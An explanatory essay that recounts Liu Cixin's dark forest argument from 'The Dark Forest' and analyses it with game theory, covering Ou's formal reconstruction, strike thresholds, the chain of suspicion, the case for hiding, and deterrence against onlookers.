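# The dark forest argument of Liu Cixin and its use in debates about AI conflict

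## What is the dark forest argument, and where did it come from?

The dark forest argument is the claim that civilizations unable to trust one another should stay hidden and destroy any other they detect. It comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a science fiction novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, in which a character offers it as the answer to the Fermi paradox. The paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of extraterrestrial civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. According to ScienceAlert, life on Earth is at least 3.5 billion years old and the right conditions have probably arisen many times in so large a universe, yet there is no credible evidence of a visit. Liu's explanation is that the galaxy may be full of civilizations, but only those that keep quiet survive.

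Readers soon applied the argument outside the novel. It now appears in writing about rivalry between states and about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The argument's linked premises come from the novel's plot, so the details of the plot matter more here than they usually would.

*The Dark Forest* is the second novel in the trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, after *The Three-Body Problem* and before *Death's End* (2010). Joel Martinsen's English translation appeared in 2015. In the first book, Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist who has despaired of humanity after the Cultural Revolution, reveals Earth's position to Trisolaris, a planet about four light years away whose three suns repeatedly destroy its civilization. The Trisolarans launch an invasion fleet that will take about four centuries to arrive. They also send sophons, subatomic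 computers that pick up everything people say or write but cannot read thoughts. The United Nations therefore appoints four "Wallfacers" to devise defenses in their heads. Three are eminent men, and the fourth is Luo Ji, an unambitious astronomer turned sociology teacher who is chosen because the Trisolarans want him dead.

### Two axioms and two concepts

Luo Ji does not know why they want him dead. The reason is a short conversation he had with Ye Wenjie at her daughter's grave, which opens the story (Liu, 2015, *The Dark Forest*, Prologue). Ye suggests that he start a science called cosmic sociology. It would study a society whose members are civilizations, about as many as the stars we can detect. Nobody could run surveys or experiments on such a society, so she tells him to derive the theory from axioms, as Euclid did.

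Ye gives Luo Ji two axioms. The survival axiom is "Survival is the primary need of civilization." The growth axiom is that civilization "continuously grows and expands" while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. She says he will also need the concepts of the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion to derive a picture of the universe from these axioms. When Luo Ji asks what the concepts mean, Ye says there is no time to explain.

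Ye gives Luo Ji the premises and leaves him to work out the conclusion. He does so years later on a frozen lake, in a scene that LitCharts' *The Dark Forest* reproduces, and afterwards he is afraid to look up at the stars. He explains the full argument to his friend Shi Qiang, a former policeman, only after nearly two centuries in hibernation.

Ye also assumes that distance hides whatever is chaotic or random inside each society. From far enough away a star is a point, so the theorist can treat a civilization as a single actor with a single aim. Luo Ji keeps this assumption when he says, "They're all identical." *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) compares his remark to neorealism, the school of international relations that explains how states behave by the system they live in rather than by their politics or morals.

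### The derivation

Luo Ji begins by defining his terms, and he sets the bar low. A benevolent civilization is one that does not attack others first; a malicious one does. The rest of the reasoning, put in order, goes like this:

1. Each civilization ranks its own survival above everything else (survival axiom). Even a small chance of extinction outweighs a large gain from trade or learning.
2. Each keeps growing while the supply of matter stays fixed (growth axiom). Civilizations with no quarrel today will compete in the long run, so none can assume that the others will stay indifferent to it.
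3. One civilization now detects another. It can make contact, leave the other alone, or destroy it.
4. Contact has a price. When the possibility of communicating comes up in the dialogue, the reply is "You'll have exposed your existence to me," a line that Bogna Konior quotes in *The Dark Forest Theory*, an essay on the internet.
5. Contact also fails to settle anything, because of the chain of suspicion. Zhang spells out the regress: A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, or whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on. Two benevolent civilizations can be caught in it, since neither can rule out that the other will strike from fear.
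6. Leaving the other alone looks safe if it is primitive. The technological explosion removes that comfort. Humanity spent a hundred thousand years or so as hunter-gatherers and several thousand as farmers, then went from the first factories to atomic weapons in about two hundred years. On a cosmic timescale that is an instant, and a weak neighbor may overtake a strong one before the strong one can react.
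7. Destruction is the only option left. Every civilization can follow the same reasoning, so each expects the same treatment from whoever finds it, and hides.

Luo Ji then gives Shi Qiang the image that the argument is named after. "Every civilization is an armed hunter stalking through the trees like a ghost," he says. The hunter is careful even about his breathing, because the forest is full of others like him. If he comes across another living thing, whether a rival hunter, an infant or a frail old man, all he can do is shoot. A passage quoted by Big Think describes humanity, which has been sending radio signals into space, as "a stupid child" who has lit a bonfire and stands beside it shouting.

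Luo Ji reaches his conclusion by elimination. The axioms establish the stakes and a reason for rivalry, suspicion rules out contact, and the technological explosion rules out ignoring the other civilization. This reasoning works only if it covers every option, and Luo Ji does not consider defense, flight, or watching and waiting. He also needs the strike to take few resources and be hard to trace, which neither axiom establishes. Liu supplies part of this in *Death's End*, where, according to SuperSummary's summary, an envoy of the Trisolarans explains that such strikes are casual and generally use small weapons that take few resources. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction by Changkun Ou, finds that the two axioms alone do not yield the conclusion.

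### Why suspicion dissolves on Earth

Shi Qiang objects that people on Earth mistrust one another and do not all end up shooting. Luo Ji answers that the chain of suspicion is short on Earth. People belong to one species, have similar cultures, depend on the same environment and live close together, so after a link or two they can talk and learn each other's intentions. Civilizations on different stars lack these conditions. Discover's *China's 'Dark Forest' Answer to 'Star Wars' Optimism* gives the vast distances and the likelihood of very different biology and society as Liu's reasons for mistrust. A reply from a civilization fifty light years away would arrive a century after the question was sent, and by then a technological explosion could have made it worthless.

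Liu distinguished sharply between relations among humans and relations with extraterrestrials. In a postscript to the American edition of *The Three-Body Problem*, quoted in Discover, he finds it strange that people who have destroyed whole civilizations on other continents become sentimental when they look at the sky. He advises people to be kind to one another on Earth and build trust between peoples, but to "attribute the worst of intentions" to whoever may live beyond the solar system. Applying the dark forest argument to relations between human governments goes against that advice.

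Two cases in the novel complicate the contrast, and one is in the prologue. Trisolarans think in electromagnetic waves that others of their kind can read, so to them "think" and "say" are synonyms. When a human collaborator tells them the story of the wolf who dresses up as a grandmother, they cannot see why the wolf would talk to the children at all. The chain of suspicion could not start among minds like these. It arises because thoughts are private, and distance makes it worse.

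The other case points the opposite way. After a single Trisolaran probe destroys nearly all of Earth's space fleet, five warships flee into deep space, each with some 2,000 people aboard. They don't have enough fuel and supplies for all five to reach another star. Their commanders are all human, are within easy radio range of one another, and have just founded a common government. Each still concludes that the others must be considering taking the other ships' supplies. A missile from one of the others hits *Natural Selection* seconds before it would have fired, and only one of the five ships flies on. Shared biology and quick communication were evidently not enough to prevent the attacks. On Earth, the crews would also have had enough to live on and superiors to answer to.

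### From theory to threat

Luo Ji tests his idea before he explains it. As a Wallfacer, he announces that he will cast a "spell" on a star called 187J3X1, fifty light years away. *Liu's "The Dark Forest" (2008)* (2021), a detailed synopsis, describes the spell as a broadcast in all directions that gives only the star's position. No result can reach Earth for a hundred years. When Luo Ji comes out of hibernation, the star still seems to be shining and people treat the Wallfacers as an old joke. Then astronomers notice that something has destroyed the star.

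Luo Ji takes this as proof. One ruined star shows only that at least one listener kills what it hears about, not that every civilization does, but one listener is enough for his purpose. He tells the Trisolarans that he will broadcast the position of Trisolaris if their attack goes ahead. Because the two worlds are neighbors and have exchanged signals, whoever came for Trisolaris would learn of Earth too, and Luo Ji expects both to perish. To make the threat believable, he ties the transmitter to his heartbeat, so that the message goes out if he dies, and points a gun at his chest. The Trisolarans turn their fleet aside and begin to share their science. According to LitCharts, in the last pages a Trisolaran suggests that seeds of love may exist elsewhere in the universe, and Luo Ji speaks of his dream that sunlight will one day reach the dark forest.

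The peace lasts for decades and breaks in *Death's End*. By then the threat rests on one person, the Swordholder, who must decide whether to press the switch. The Trisolarans study each candidate and estimate a "degree of deterrence", roughly the chance that he or she would press it. Zhang puts this at about 90 percent for Luo Ji, 100 percent for the ruthless Thomas Wade, and 10 percent for Cheng Xin, an aerospace engineer whom the public prefers because she is humane. The Trisolarans attack as soon as she takes over from Luo Ji.

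A little arithmetic shows why the change of holder mattered so much. Let *p* be the chance that the Swordholder acts, *V* the value to the Trisolarans of taking Earth unpunished, and *L* their loss if the broadcast goes out. Compared with keeping the peace, attacking pays when

(1 − *p*)*V* > *pL*.

To justify an attack, Earth would have to be worth more than nine times the loss if *p* is 90 percent, but only more than a ninth of the loss if *p* is 10 percent. If survival really outranks everything, though, even a one-in-ten chance of annihilation should rule out an attack, whatever Earth is worth. The Trisolarans' choice makes sense only because staying at home under three unstable suns also threatens their survival.

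Cheng Xin does not press the switch, and the Trisolarans conquer Earth. They have still misjudged, because a human crew in deep space sends the broadcast instead. An unknown civilization destroys Trisolaris, and another strike eventually destroys the solar system. Before that second strike, people on Earth look for a "cosmic safety notice", a signal that would prove to everyone watching that they are harmless. Such a signal is the one remedy that would break the chain of suspicion, but a civilization capable of a technological explosion would find it very hard to provide.

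### What came before Liu

Writers had imagined a dangerous universe long before 2008. *Where to Search For Life* (2026), a paper that treats science fiction as a source of prophecy, lists Murray Leinster (1945) and Greg Bear (1987) among those who had already compared the safest policy in space to that of a defenseless person in a forest full of predators. Leinster's story "First Contact" comes close to the chain of suspicion. A human ship and an alien ship meet, and neither crew dares to leave in case the other follows and finds its planet. Leinster thought clever people could solve this problem, and his crews escape by swapping ships after removing anything that would let one trace the other.

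Fred Saberhagen's stories about berserkers, self-reproducing war machines that roam the galaxy destroying all life, began to appear in 1963. The astronomer and novelist David Brin called such machines "deadly probes" in "The Great Silence" (1983), a survey of proposed answers to the Fermi paradox. Brin pointed out that a single civilization has to release them only once for them to silence every newcomer shortly after it discovers radio. Milan Ćirković, in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a similar survey, adds that the builders need not have meant any harm, because probes could become weapons by accident. In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), machines of this sort destroy the Earth, and one character likens humanity to an infant crying in the woods and drawing the wolves.

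Liu added a motive. Saberhagen's and Brin's killers are machines following a murderous or faulty instruction, and everyone else is a victim. Bear takes his wolves as given. Liu's hunters can be ordinary civilizations that would rather live in peace but reason their way to shooting. This changes what the silence would mean, because deadly probes leave an empty galaxy, whereas the dark forest may be full of survivors hiding from each other. Liu's version also gives the weak a weapon that Brin's scenario lacks, since anyone who knows an enemy's location can have others do the killing.

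### Some terms from game theory

Because Liu's civilizations reason about one another's reasoning, economists and philosophers can restate their problem in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Navarro and Pereau do this for the dilemmas of all three novels in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*. A small example can introduce most of the terms that recur in the debate.

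Suppose civilizations A and B have found each other, and each must wait or strike without knowing what the other will do. In the invented payoffs below, A's comes first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A strikes** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its choice alone. This game has two equilibria. If both wait, striking would lower A's payoff from 10 to 8. If both strike, waiting would lower it from 4 to 0. The same holds for B. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, and *Dark Forest Theory* arrives at the same kind of game for two civilizations that have located each other.

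Both sides do better when both wait, but striking can still be the safer choice. Suppose A has no idea what B will do and treats it as a coin toss. Waiting then brings A 10 or 0, an average of 5, and striking brings 8 or 4, an average of 6. Striking is therefore risk-dominant, meaning it is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to wait or strike. In this table, A should strike if it puts the chance of B striking above one third. If weapons become more expensive, so that striking brings 2 less in every case, both equilibria remain, but striking averages only 4 and waiting becomes risk-dominant. A should then strike only if it puts the chance of B striking above two thirds, even though the players trust each other no more than before.

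In a Hobbesian trap, named after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, two parties both prefer peace but attack because each fears that the other will. The economist Thomas Schelling called the mechanism "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" and illustrated it with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but either may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Liu's chain of suspicion is the same situation between civilizations light years apart.

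Strategists also distinguish two kinds of first strike, an attack made before the other side has attacked. A preemptive strike responds to an attack thought to be imminent, while a preventive strike responds to a rival's expected growth in power, and its target may be harmless at the time. Accounts of Liu's argument tend to blur the two. *'The Dark Forest' by Liu Cixin* (2017), a reader's review, describes civilizations that "preemptively strike" any developing civilization before it can become a threat, which is prevention by these definitions. Luo Ji's reasoning includes grounds for both kinds of strike. The chain of suspicion is a reason for preemption, and good evidence of peaceful intentions would weaken it. The technological explosion is a reason for prevention, which the same evidence would weaken much less, because a neighbor that is sincerely peaceful now cannot show what it will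 want, or be able to do, once it has grown.

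## Do the axioms make hiding and striking first rational for two civilizations?

In 2026, Changkun Ou tried to turn Luo Ji's argument into a formal proof. Ou posted *Dark Forest Theory* in April and revised it in September, writing the theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematics is therefore sound, but a computer can't check whether the assumptions fit a real civilization. With only two civilizations, hiding follows from weak assumptions, while striking first requires much stronger ones. Striking first is the safer choice only if strikes succeed fairly often, and it is the only reasonable choice only if the probability that a strike fails is lower than the probability that the other side is dangerous.

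### What the axioms leave out

To use the survival axiom in calculations, Ou interprets it strictly to mean that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not, whatever else differs. Extinction then counts as a loss of *M*, a very large number, and everything else a civilization values counts as an ordinary gain or loss. The ordinary gains must have an upper limit, because otherwise a large enough gain would outweigh extinction, however large *M* was.

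Ou then describes several worlds in which both axioms hold but the conclusion fails. In one, each side can verify that the other is peaceful, so a strike would remove no danger and might provoke a reply, and hiding would serve no purpose. In another, something enforces treaties. If a strike destroys its target with probability *q*, an enforcer that destroys aggressors with probability *q*² is enough to make waiting the better choice, whatever the other side does. When strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, for example, the enforcer has to destroy only about half of the aggressors. Very strong defenses would also keep the peace, because neither side would gain from a strike that cannot succeed. Frequent dealings between neighbors would too, because each could punish a betrayal later, although distance makes that harder.

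All the axioms establish, then, is that civilizations may have something to fight over. Ou gets from there to the dark forest by adding five conditions:

1. No authority can enforce agreements or punish those who break them.
2. Neither side can verify the other's intentions. Peaceful and hostile civilizations can send identical messages, so a message changes nobody's estimate.
3. Nothing travels faster than light, so any answer is out of date when it arrives.
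4. A civilization's technology may leap ahead in less time than an exchange of messages takes.
5. Striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the striker's chance of survival.

The conclusion depends on five assumptions. Liu names two of them, the chain of suspicion (civilizations can't be sure of each other's intentions) and the technological explosion (a civilization's technology can leap ahead). Luo Ji mentions a third, the distance between civilizations. He takes the other two for granted, that nobody keeps order among the stars and that striking first gives an advantage. Ou shows that if any one of the five is dropped, some part of the conclusion can fail.

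In this reconstruction, civilizations understand each other's messages but cannot tell whether to believe them, because a hostile civilization would also declare its goodwill. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that the messages would mean anything in the first place. On the most influential view in the philosophy of language, an utterance gets its meaning from its use in a context, so people can learn an unknown language only by watching and dealing with its speakers. A signal from another star comes without context, and the distance rules out a real exchange on any timescale that matters to us. This makes suspicion harder to resolve, since even a civilization with good evidence of its own peacefulness would struggle to explain it. Actions may work better than messages, because visibly dismantling weapons, for example, needs less translation than a promise to do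 so.

### When striking beats waiting

Suppose that two civilizations have located each other and each must strike or wait. The other side may already be hostile, with probability *p*. Or it may be peaceful now and grow into a lethal threat before anyone can check, with probability *γ*. Together these give the base threat, *π*, which is the probability that the other side will strike whatever one does:

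*π* = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *γ*)

If *p* and *γ* are each 5 percent, *π* is just under 10 percent. *π* cannot fall to zero as long as intentions stay hidden and technology may leap ahead by any amount.

A peaceful neighbor may also strike out of fear, so the full probability that the other side strikes, *r*, can be higher than *π*. Let *K* be the cost of launching a strike. A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is *rqM*. A civilization that strikes is safe if it succeeds. If it fails, the target learns who fired and strikes back, again with success *q*, so the striker's expected loss is (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is the better choice when

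*rqM* > (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*

and dividing both sides by *qM* gives the strike threshold:

*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*)

If launching a strike takes almost no resources, a civilization should strike when it is more likely to be attacked than its own strike is to fail. For example, if strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, it should strike only if it puts the chance of an attack above 30 percent.

Not every risk of extinction justifies striking, even for a civilization that cares only about survival. Luo Ji reasons as if extinction were so bad that any risk of it did. Making *M* larger shrinks the last term of the threshold toward zero but leaves 1 − *q* unchanged, because both choices put survival at stake. If extinction becomes ten times worse, the expected harm from an enemy's strike grows tenfold, and so does the expected harm from retaliation after a failed strike of one's own.

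Kwan Hong Tan's *Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (September 2026) reaches a rule of the same form. In a Bayesian game, players assign probabilities to what kind of opponent they face. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), which compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, quotes Tan's result that a civilization receiving a signal should strike exactly when μ reaches the threshold *C*/*D*. Presumably μ is the probability the receiver assigns to the sender being dangerous, *C* is the striker's loss from attacking, and *D* is the damage the strike would prevent. Ou's threshold is also a ratio, the striker's expected loss, (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*, divided by the expected loss from an enemy's strike, *qM*. Under either rule, a rational civilization can fear the other to some degree and still wait.

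### Peace and war as rival equilibria

The value of *r* depends on what the other side decides, and the other side is making the same estimate. If all peaceful civilizations wait, only the base threat remains and *r* equals *π*. Waiting is then the best reply as long as *π* is no higher than the threshold. If everyone strikes, *r* is 1, and striking is the best reply as long as *K* is less than *q*²*M*. Both conditions can hold at once, so the game is a stag hunt with a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one.

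A tipping point lies between them. If the base threat is 10 percent, a strike has a 70 percent chance of success and the launch cost is negligible, the tipping point is 22 percent. If more than 22 percent of peaceful civilizations would strike, the rest should strike too.

A civilization that has no idea what a peaceful neighbor will do might give even odds that it strikes. The total risk of an attack is then (1 + *π*)/2, and comparing this with the threshold shows when striking is risk-dominant. For negligible launch costs the condition is

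*q* > (1 − *π*)/2

If *π* is 10 percent, striking becomes the safer choice once strikes succeed more than 45 percent of the time. Above 90 percent, a strike is less likely to fail than the other side is to be a threat, and the peaceful equilibrium disappears. Three cases with the same base threat show the difference:

| | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike if *r* is above | 70% | 30% | 5% |
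| Risk of death after striking | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| Risk of death after waiting, if peaceful civilizations wait | 3% | 7% | 9.5% |
| Risk of death after waiting, if half of them strike | 16.5% | 38.5% | 52% |
| Equilibria | peace and war | peace and war | war only |
| Safer choice | waiting | striking | striking |

If a strike has a 30 percent chance of success, waiting is safer than striking, even for a civilization that thinks its neighbor is only 50 percent likely to hold back. Striking is as dangerous as it would be at 70 percent, because the first strike fails more often but so does the reply, and the two effects happen to cancel.

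The middle case is the Hobbesian trap. If both sides could trust each other to wait, each would face a 7 percent risk of death, a third of the risk they run by striking. But a civilization that waits when the other strikes is in far more danger than one that strikes, so both may strike.

When strikes succeed 95 percent of the time, a civilization does better to strike even if it knows that every peaceful neighbor will wait. If it waits, the chance that its neighbor is dangerous leaves it with a 9.5 percent risk of death, and striking lowers that to about 5 percent. A small chance of a dangerous neighbor and a weapon that rarely fails are therefore enough to make striking first rational, even without mutual suspicion.

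A 1993 theorem by Carlsson and van Damme, which Ou proves again for this game, gives a reason to assume even odds. Suppose each civilization measures *q* with some random error. A civilization whose measurement falls exactly on the borderline cannot tell whether the other side's measurement was higher or lower, so it has to give even odds that the other side will strike. From this, Ou shows that the only equilibrium is for both sides to strike when they measure *q* above (1 − *π*)/2 and wait when they measure it below. The proof assumes that both sides make the same kind of errors and that each knows the other reasons this way, which is a lot to expect of species that have never met.

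Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis had reached the violent equilibrium eight years earlier with a shorter argument. Dam reports that they began with a game between the United States and the Soviet Union in which war is risk-dominant, and applied the result to first contact. They write that "Our risk dominant strategy is to attack first" but add that concluding we ought to do so "might be premature". Ou's formula supports their caution, because whether attack is risk-dominant depends on *q* and *π*, and nobody knows either value for an alien civilization. Players also may not make the risk-dominant choice, as the two superpowers never attacked each other directly during the Cold War.

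Ou's payoffs leave *r* out of the striker's expected loss, which assumes that the striker hits first even when the other side is about to strike too. Two civilizations cannot both hit first. With perfect weapons, the formula implies that each would certainly destroy the other and that both would survive. If a coin toss decides whose strike lands first when both strike, then, leaving out *K*, the threshold rises to (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*/2), which is 82, 46 and 9.5 percent in the three cases. The verdicts stay the same, although the last one only just holds. Strikes that can cross in flight would weaken the argument more, because destroying the other side does not stop a weapon already on its way. This could easily happen between stars, where even a strike at the speed of light takes years to arrive.

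### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Liu's hunters reach certainty because each further link in the chain of suspicion seems to add some danger. The obvious way to write this down is to let each new estimate of the danger, *r*′, build on the last one:

*r*′ = *π* + (1 − *π*)*r*

In words, the other side strikes if it is a base threat; otherwise, it strikes with a probability equal to the current level of fear. Starting from a base threat of 10 percent, the estimates run 10, 19, 27 and 34 percent. They pass 50 percent after six steps and 90 percent after twenty-one. With any base threat above zero, the estimate approaches certainty. This would prove Luo Ji right, as the version of *Dark Forest Theory* that Ou posted in April concluded.

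Ou withdrew it in September. The algebra is correct, but the formula assumes, though nobody had argued for it, that the share of peaceful civilizations that strike always matches their level of fear, so that a 20 percent fear of attack makes 20 percent of them strike. That is true only if their strike thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Some peaceful civilizations would then have to be ready to destroy a neighbor at almost no provocation, and neither the axioms nor the five conditions imply that such civilizations exist.

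The corrected formula replaces the last *r* with *F*(*r*), the share of peaceful civilizations whose thresholds lie below the current level of fear. If all civilizations are alike, they share one threshold, about 1 − *q*, so either every peaceful civilization strikes or none does. With a base threat of 10 percent and a strike success of 70 percent, the threshold is 30 percent. A peaceful civilization doesn't strike at 10 percent, and its neighbor knows this, so the estimate stays at 10 percent however long they both think about it. If strike success rises to 95 percent, the threshold falls to 5 percent. Every peaceful civilization is over it from the start, and the estimate rises to 100 percent in one step.

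If civilizations differ, some may strike while others hold back. Suppose the base threat is again 10 percent, and 30 percent of peaceful civilizations have excellent weapons and strike at any risk above 5 percent, while the rest strike only above 50 percent. The well-armed group strikes at once, which raises the danger to 37 percent, still too low for the rest to strike. If half of the peaceful civilizations were well armed, the danger would reach 55 percent and the rest would strike too.

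Extra rounds of reasoning are therefore harmless in themselves. The outcome depends on how much fear the most nervous civilizations need before they shoot, and whether their shooting is enough to alarm the next most nervous. This also better explains the battle between the five human warships in the novel, which happened even though the ships could communicate quickly. Deadly weapons at close range meant a high *q* and the shortage of supplies meant a high *π*, which together lead to a massacre without any long regress of suspicion.

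In the middle case of the table, where peace is still possible, the chain of suspicion doesn't determine whether to strike first. Mutual restraint remains an equilibrium, and it's the better one for both sides. War is tempting because neither side knows which equilibrium the other expects. A shared custom or a single reliable sign might settle this ordinary uncertainty about a stranger, though nothing could settle infinite fear.

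### Why hiding needs less

The decision to hide comes earlier, before anyone has found anyone, and it has a simpler structure. Ou compares a civilization that broadcasts with one that keeps quiet. Broadcasting raises the chance of detection from *λ*<sub>H</sub> to *λ*<sub>R</sub>. Detection raises the risk of extinction from *ρ*<sub>0</sub> to *ρ*<sub>D</sub>. On the other side are the benefits of open contact, *B*, and the cost of staying hidden, *C*. Hiding is better when

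(*λ*<sub>R</sub> − *λ*<sub>H</sub>)(*ρ*<sub>D</sub> − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)*M* > *B* + *C*

Here *M* appears on only one side of the comparison, so a large enough *M* always outweighs the other side. This doesn't hold for striking, where *M* appears on both sides because a failed strike may also end in extinction.

Hiding can be rational even when the threat is small and striking first is not. In the earlier case where striking was a bad idea, the base threat was 10 percent and a strike had a 30 percent chance of success. If only hostile civilizations strike, a detected civilization has a 3 percent chance of being destroyed. If undetected civilizations face no such danger and broadcasting raises the chance of detection by only 0.1 percentage points, broadcasting adds 3 in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. Hiding is still better if extinction is more than about 33,000 times as bad as giving up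 contact and staying concealed, and a civilization that puts survival above everything else would judge that it is.

Hiding is therefore rational as long as some civilizations are hostile and broadcasting makes one easier to find. This doesn't depend on which equilibrium follows detection, what civilizations believe about each other's beliefs, or how often strikes succeed, as long as some do. A civilization can also hide whether or not others do. When strikes usually fail, civilizations still hide, so "the forest is still dark", as Ou puts it, but they no longer hunt each other.

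Luo Ji argues for hiding and striking together, as if any reason to fear the hunters were also a reason to become one. In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, an essay on his economics blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith separates the claim "You should be afraid of Space Hitler" from the claim "It's rational for you to become Space Hitler." The practical advice of Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis also favors hiding. Because contacting an alien civilization is relatively easy once its location is known, they regard that location as an information hazard, meaning knowledge that would be very dangerous to spread.

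The case for silence has its own weakness, because Ou treats *B*, the benefits of contact, as ordinary gains such as trade. No ordinary gain can outweigh *M*. But contact might help a civilization survive. A neighbor could warn it of an undiscovered danger or teach it a vital technology. Then *M* would appear on both sides of the formula, and the answer would depend on whether contact saves more civilizations than it kills. In Liu's own story, for example, Ye Wenjie's message offers the Trisolarans a way off their doomed planet.

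### What the result depends on

Ou computes the base threat, *π*, by adding the chance that a neighbor is hostile to the chance that it becomes able to destroy others, and the result depends heavily on this choice. It treats the power to destroy as the will to destroy. Ou acknowledges that this is an interpretation of the technological explosion and does not follow from it. Suppose a strike succeeds 95 percent of the time, so that peace is impossible when the base threat exceeds 5 percent. If a neighbor has a 2 percent chance of being hostile and an 8 percent chance of growing dangerously strong, counting both gives a base threat of about 10 percent, which rules out peace. Counting only hostility gives 2 percent, and peace becomes an equilibrium. Striking would still be risk-dominant, but restraint would no longer be irrational.

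The growth axiom could explain why power might turn into hostility, but it isn't part of the formal model. Ou suggests that competition for resources probably raises the base threat, but the proofs don't depend on this. Anyone who wants to count a neighbor's strength as hostility still has to show that a civilization able to take what it wants would rather destroy its neighbors than trade with them or expand in another direction. Leaving out the axiom also makes the theorems more general, because two civilizations with no conflict over resources can fall into the same trap if each thinks the other might be dangerous.

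The technological explosion is weaker support for a first strike than it seems. Uneven growth creates a threat only if the fluctuations are large enough to make a weak neighbor lethal, and Ou proves a limit on how often that happens. Suppose a neighbor on its expected course would still be a thousand times too weak to destroy anyone by the time a message could be answered, and that its strength typically strays from that course by a factor of about 2.7. The chance that it becomes lethal in time is then at most about 2 percent. Human technology has never jumped by orders of magnitude in an instant, although one civilization is a very small sample.

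Fast growth also makes strikes less reliable, because the weapon must reach the neighbor before the explosion happens. Luo Ji overlooks this. Kuusela and Roy's simulation paper, *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), repeats the objection that a target may be stronger than its attacker by the time the attack arrives. In Ou's terms, the explosion raises the base threat, *π*, but lowers the chance that a strike succeeds, *q*. Suppose *π* rises from 10 to 30 percent and *q* falls from 70 to 30 percent. Striking would now be safer only if *q* were above 35 percent, so the civilization should wait, even though its neighbor has become three times as dangerous.

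Morality could also change the answer. Kuusela and Roy treat the downside of attacking as mainly moral, because the resources needed for a weapon would be negligible to an advanced civilization. If *K* has this meaning, the strike threshold shows how strong a moral objection must be to change the answer. In the middle case of the table, waiting becomes the safer choice for a civilization that considers an unprovoked attack more than 17.5 percent as bad as its own extinction. With a strike success of 95 percent, an objection of about 5 percent is enough to restore the peaceful equilibrium. The survival axiom rules out objections of this size, since under it nothing can weigh against survival. But people do accept some risk to their lives rather than kill someone who may be innocent, and a civilization might do the same.

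Hidden intentions are perhaps the easiest of the five conditions to question, because a signal can be informative if honest senders gain from sending it and dishonest ones would lose. The economist Michael Spence argued that education can show an employer that a worker is able if less able workers find it too difficult to be worth acquiring. Irreversible disarmament might work the same way among civilizations. Suppose that any civilization gains 10 from being trusted, and that by disarming a peaceful one loses 6 and a hostile one, which had plans for its weapons, loses 15. Only the peaceful civilization will disarm, so its neighbor can trust the signal. Once such a signal exists, a civilization that doesn't send it reveals that it is hostile. The "cosmic safety notice" in *Death's End* is one such signal. It is most useful to a civilization that others have already found, since a hidden one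 would have to reveal itself to send it.

Ou's two civilizations are also alone in the universe, so a failed strike reveals the striker only to its target, and a successful one leaves no witnesses. Jebari has since come to doubt that first contact would involve only two civilizations. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argue that finding one civilization nearby would be evidence of many more undiscovered ones.

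## What changes when other civilizations may be watching?

Onlookers can make an otherwise safe strike reckless, because anyone who sees it learns that the striker exists, roughly where it is, and that it kills strangers. In the earlier case where strikes succeed 70 percent of the time, a striker has a 21 percent risk of death, and striking improves its chance of survival if the neighbor is more than 30 percent likely to attack. If ten onlookers each have a 5 percent chance of noticing the strike and destroying the striker, the risk of death after striking rises to 53 percent, and striking helps only if the neighbor is more than 75 percent likely to attack. With nineteen onlookers, striking doesn't improve the chance of survival even if the neighbor is certain to attack.

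These numbers are invented, but *Dark Forest Theory* proves the general pattern. The payoff from striking falls with each third party that may see the strike, and if the target has enough allies, waiting is better whatever the target does. More civilizations also strengthen the case for hiding, since each might attack whoever it finds.

Luo Ji's threat against Trisolaris depends on some stranger firing at it, but he never asks what the stranger risks by firing.

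### The attacker's four problems

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, approaches the question through nuclear strategy and does not mention Liu, whose novel had not yet appeared in English. Korhonen takes the fear behind a first strike seriously, since any ship that can cross between stars in a reasonable time is also a weapon. A one-ton probe at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 billion tons of TNT, about half of Korhonen's figure for the world's nuclear stockpile. But a civilization gains no security from destroying a neighbor that could never harm it. The only targets worth attacking are those that could become dangerous, and they might retaliate.

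To escape punishment, an attacker needs four things to go right. It must identify everything that matters in the target's system, hit it hard enough, end the target's ability to retaliate for good, and have no third party able and willing to attack it afterwards. Korhonen multiplies the four probabilities:

*P*(punished) = 1 − *P*(identified) × *P*(hit) × *P*(destroyed) × *P*(no third party)

If an attacker can escape punishment only when four independent conditions hold, and it is 95 percent sure of each, it still has an 18.5 percent chance of being punished. At 90 percent each, the chance is 34 percent. Korhonen cites a study of nuclear forces that treated the ability to destroy any ten cities as enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 percent of the population, so Korhonen suggests that threatening a loss of between 1 and 10 percent of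 the total may be enough.

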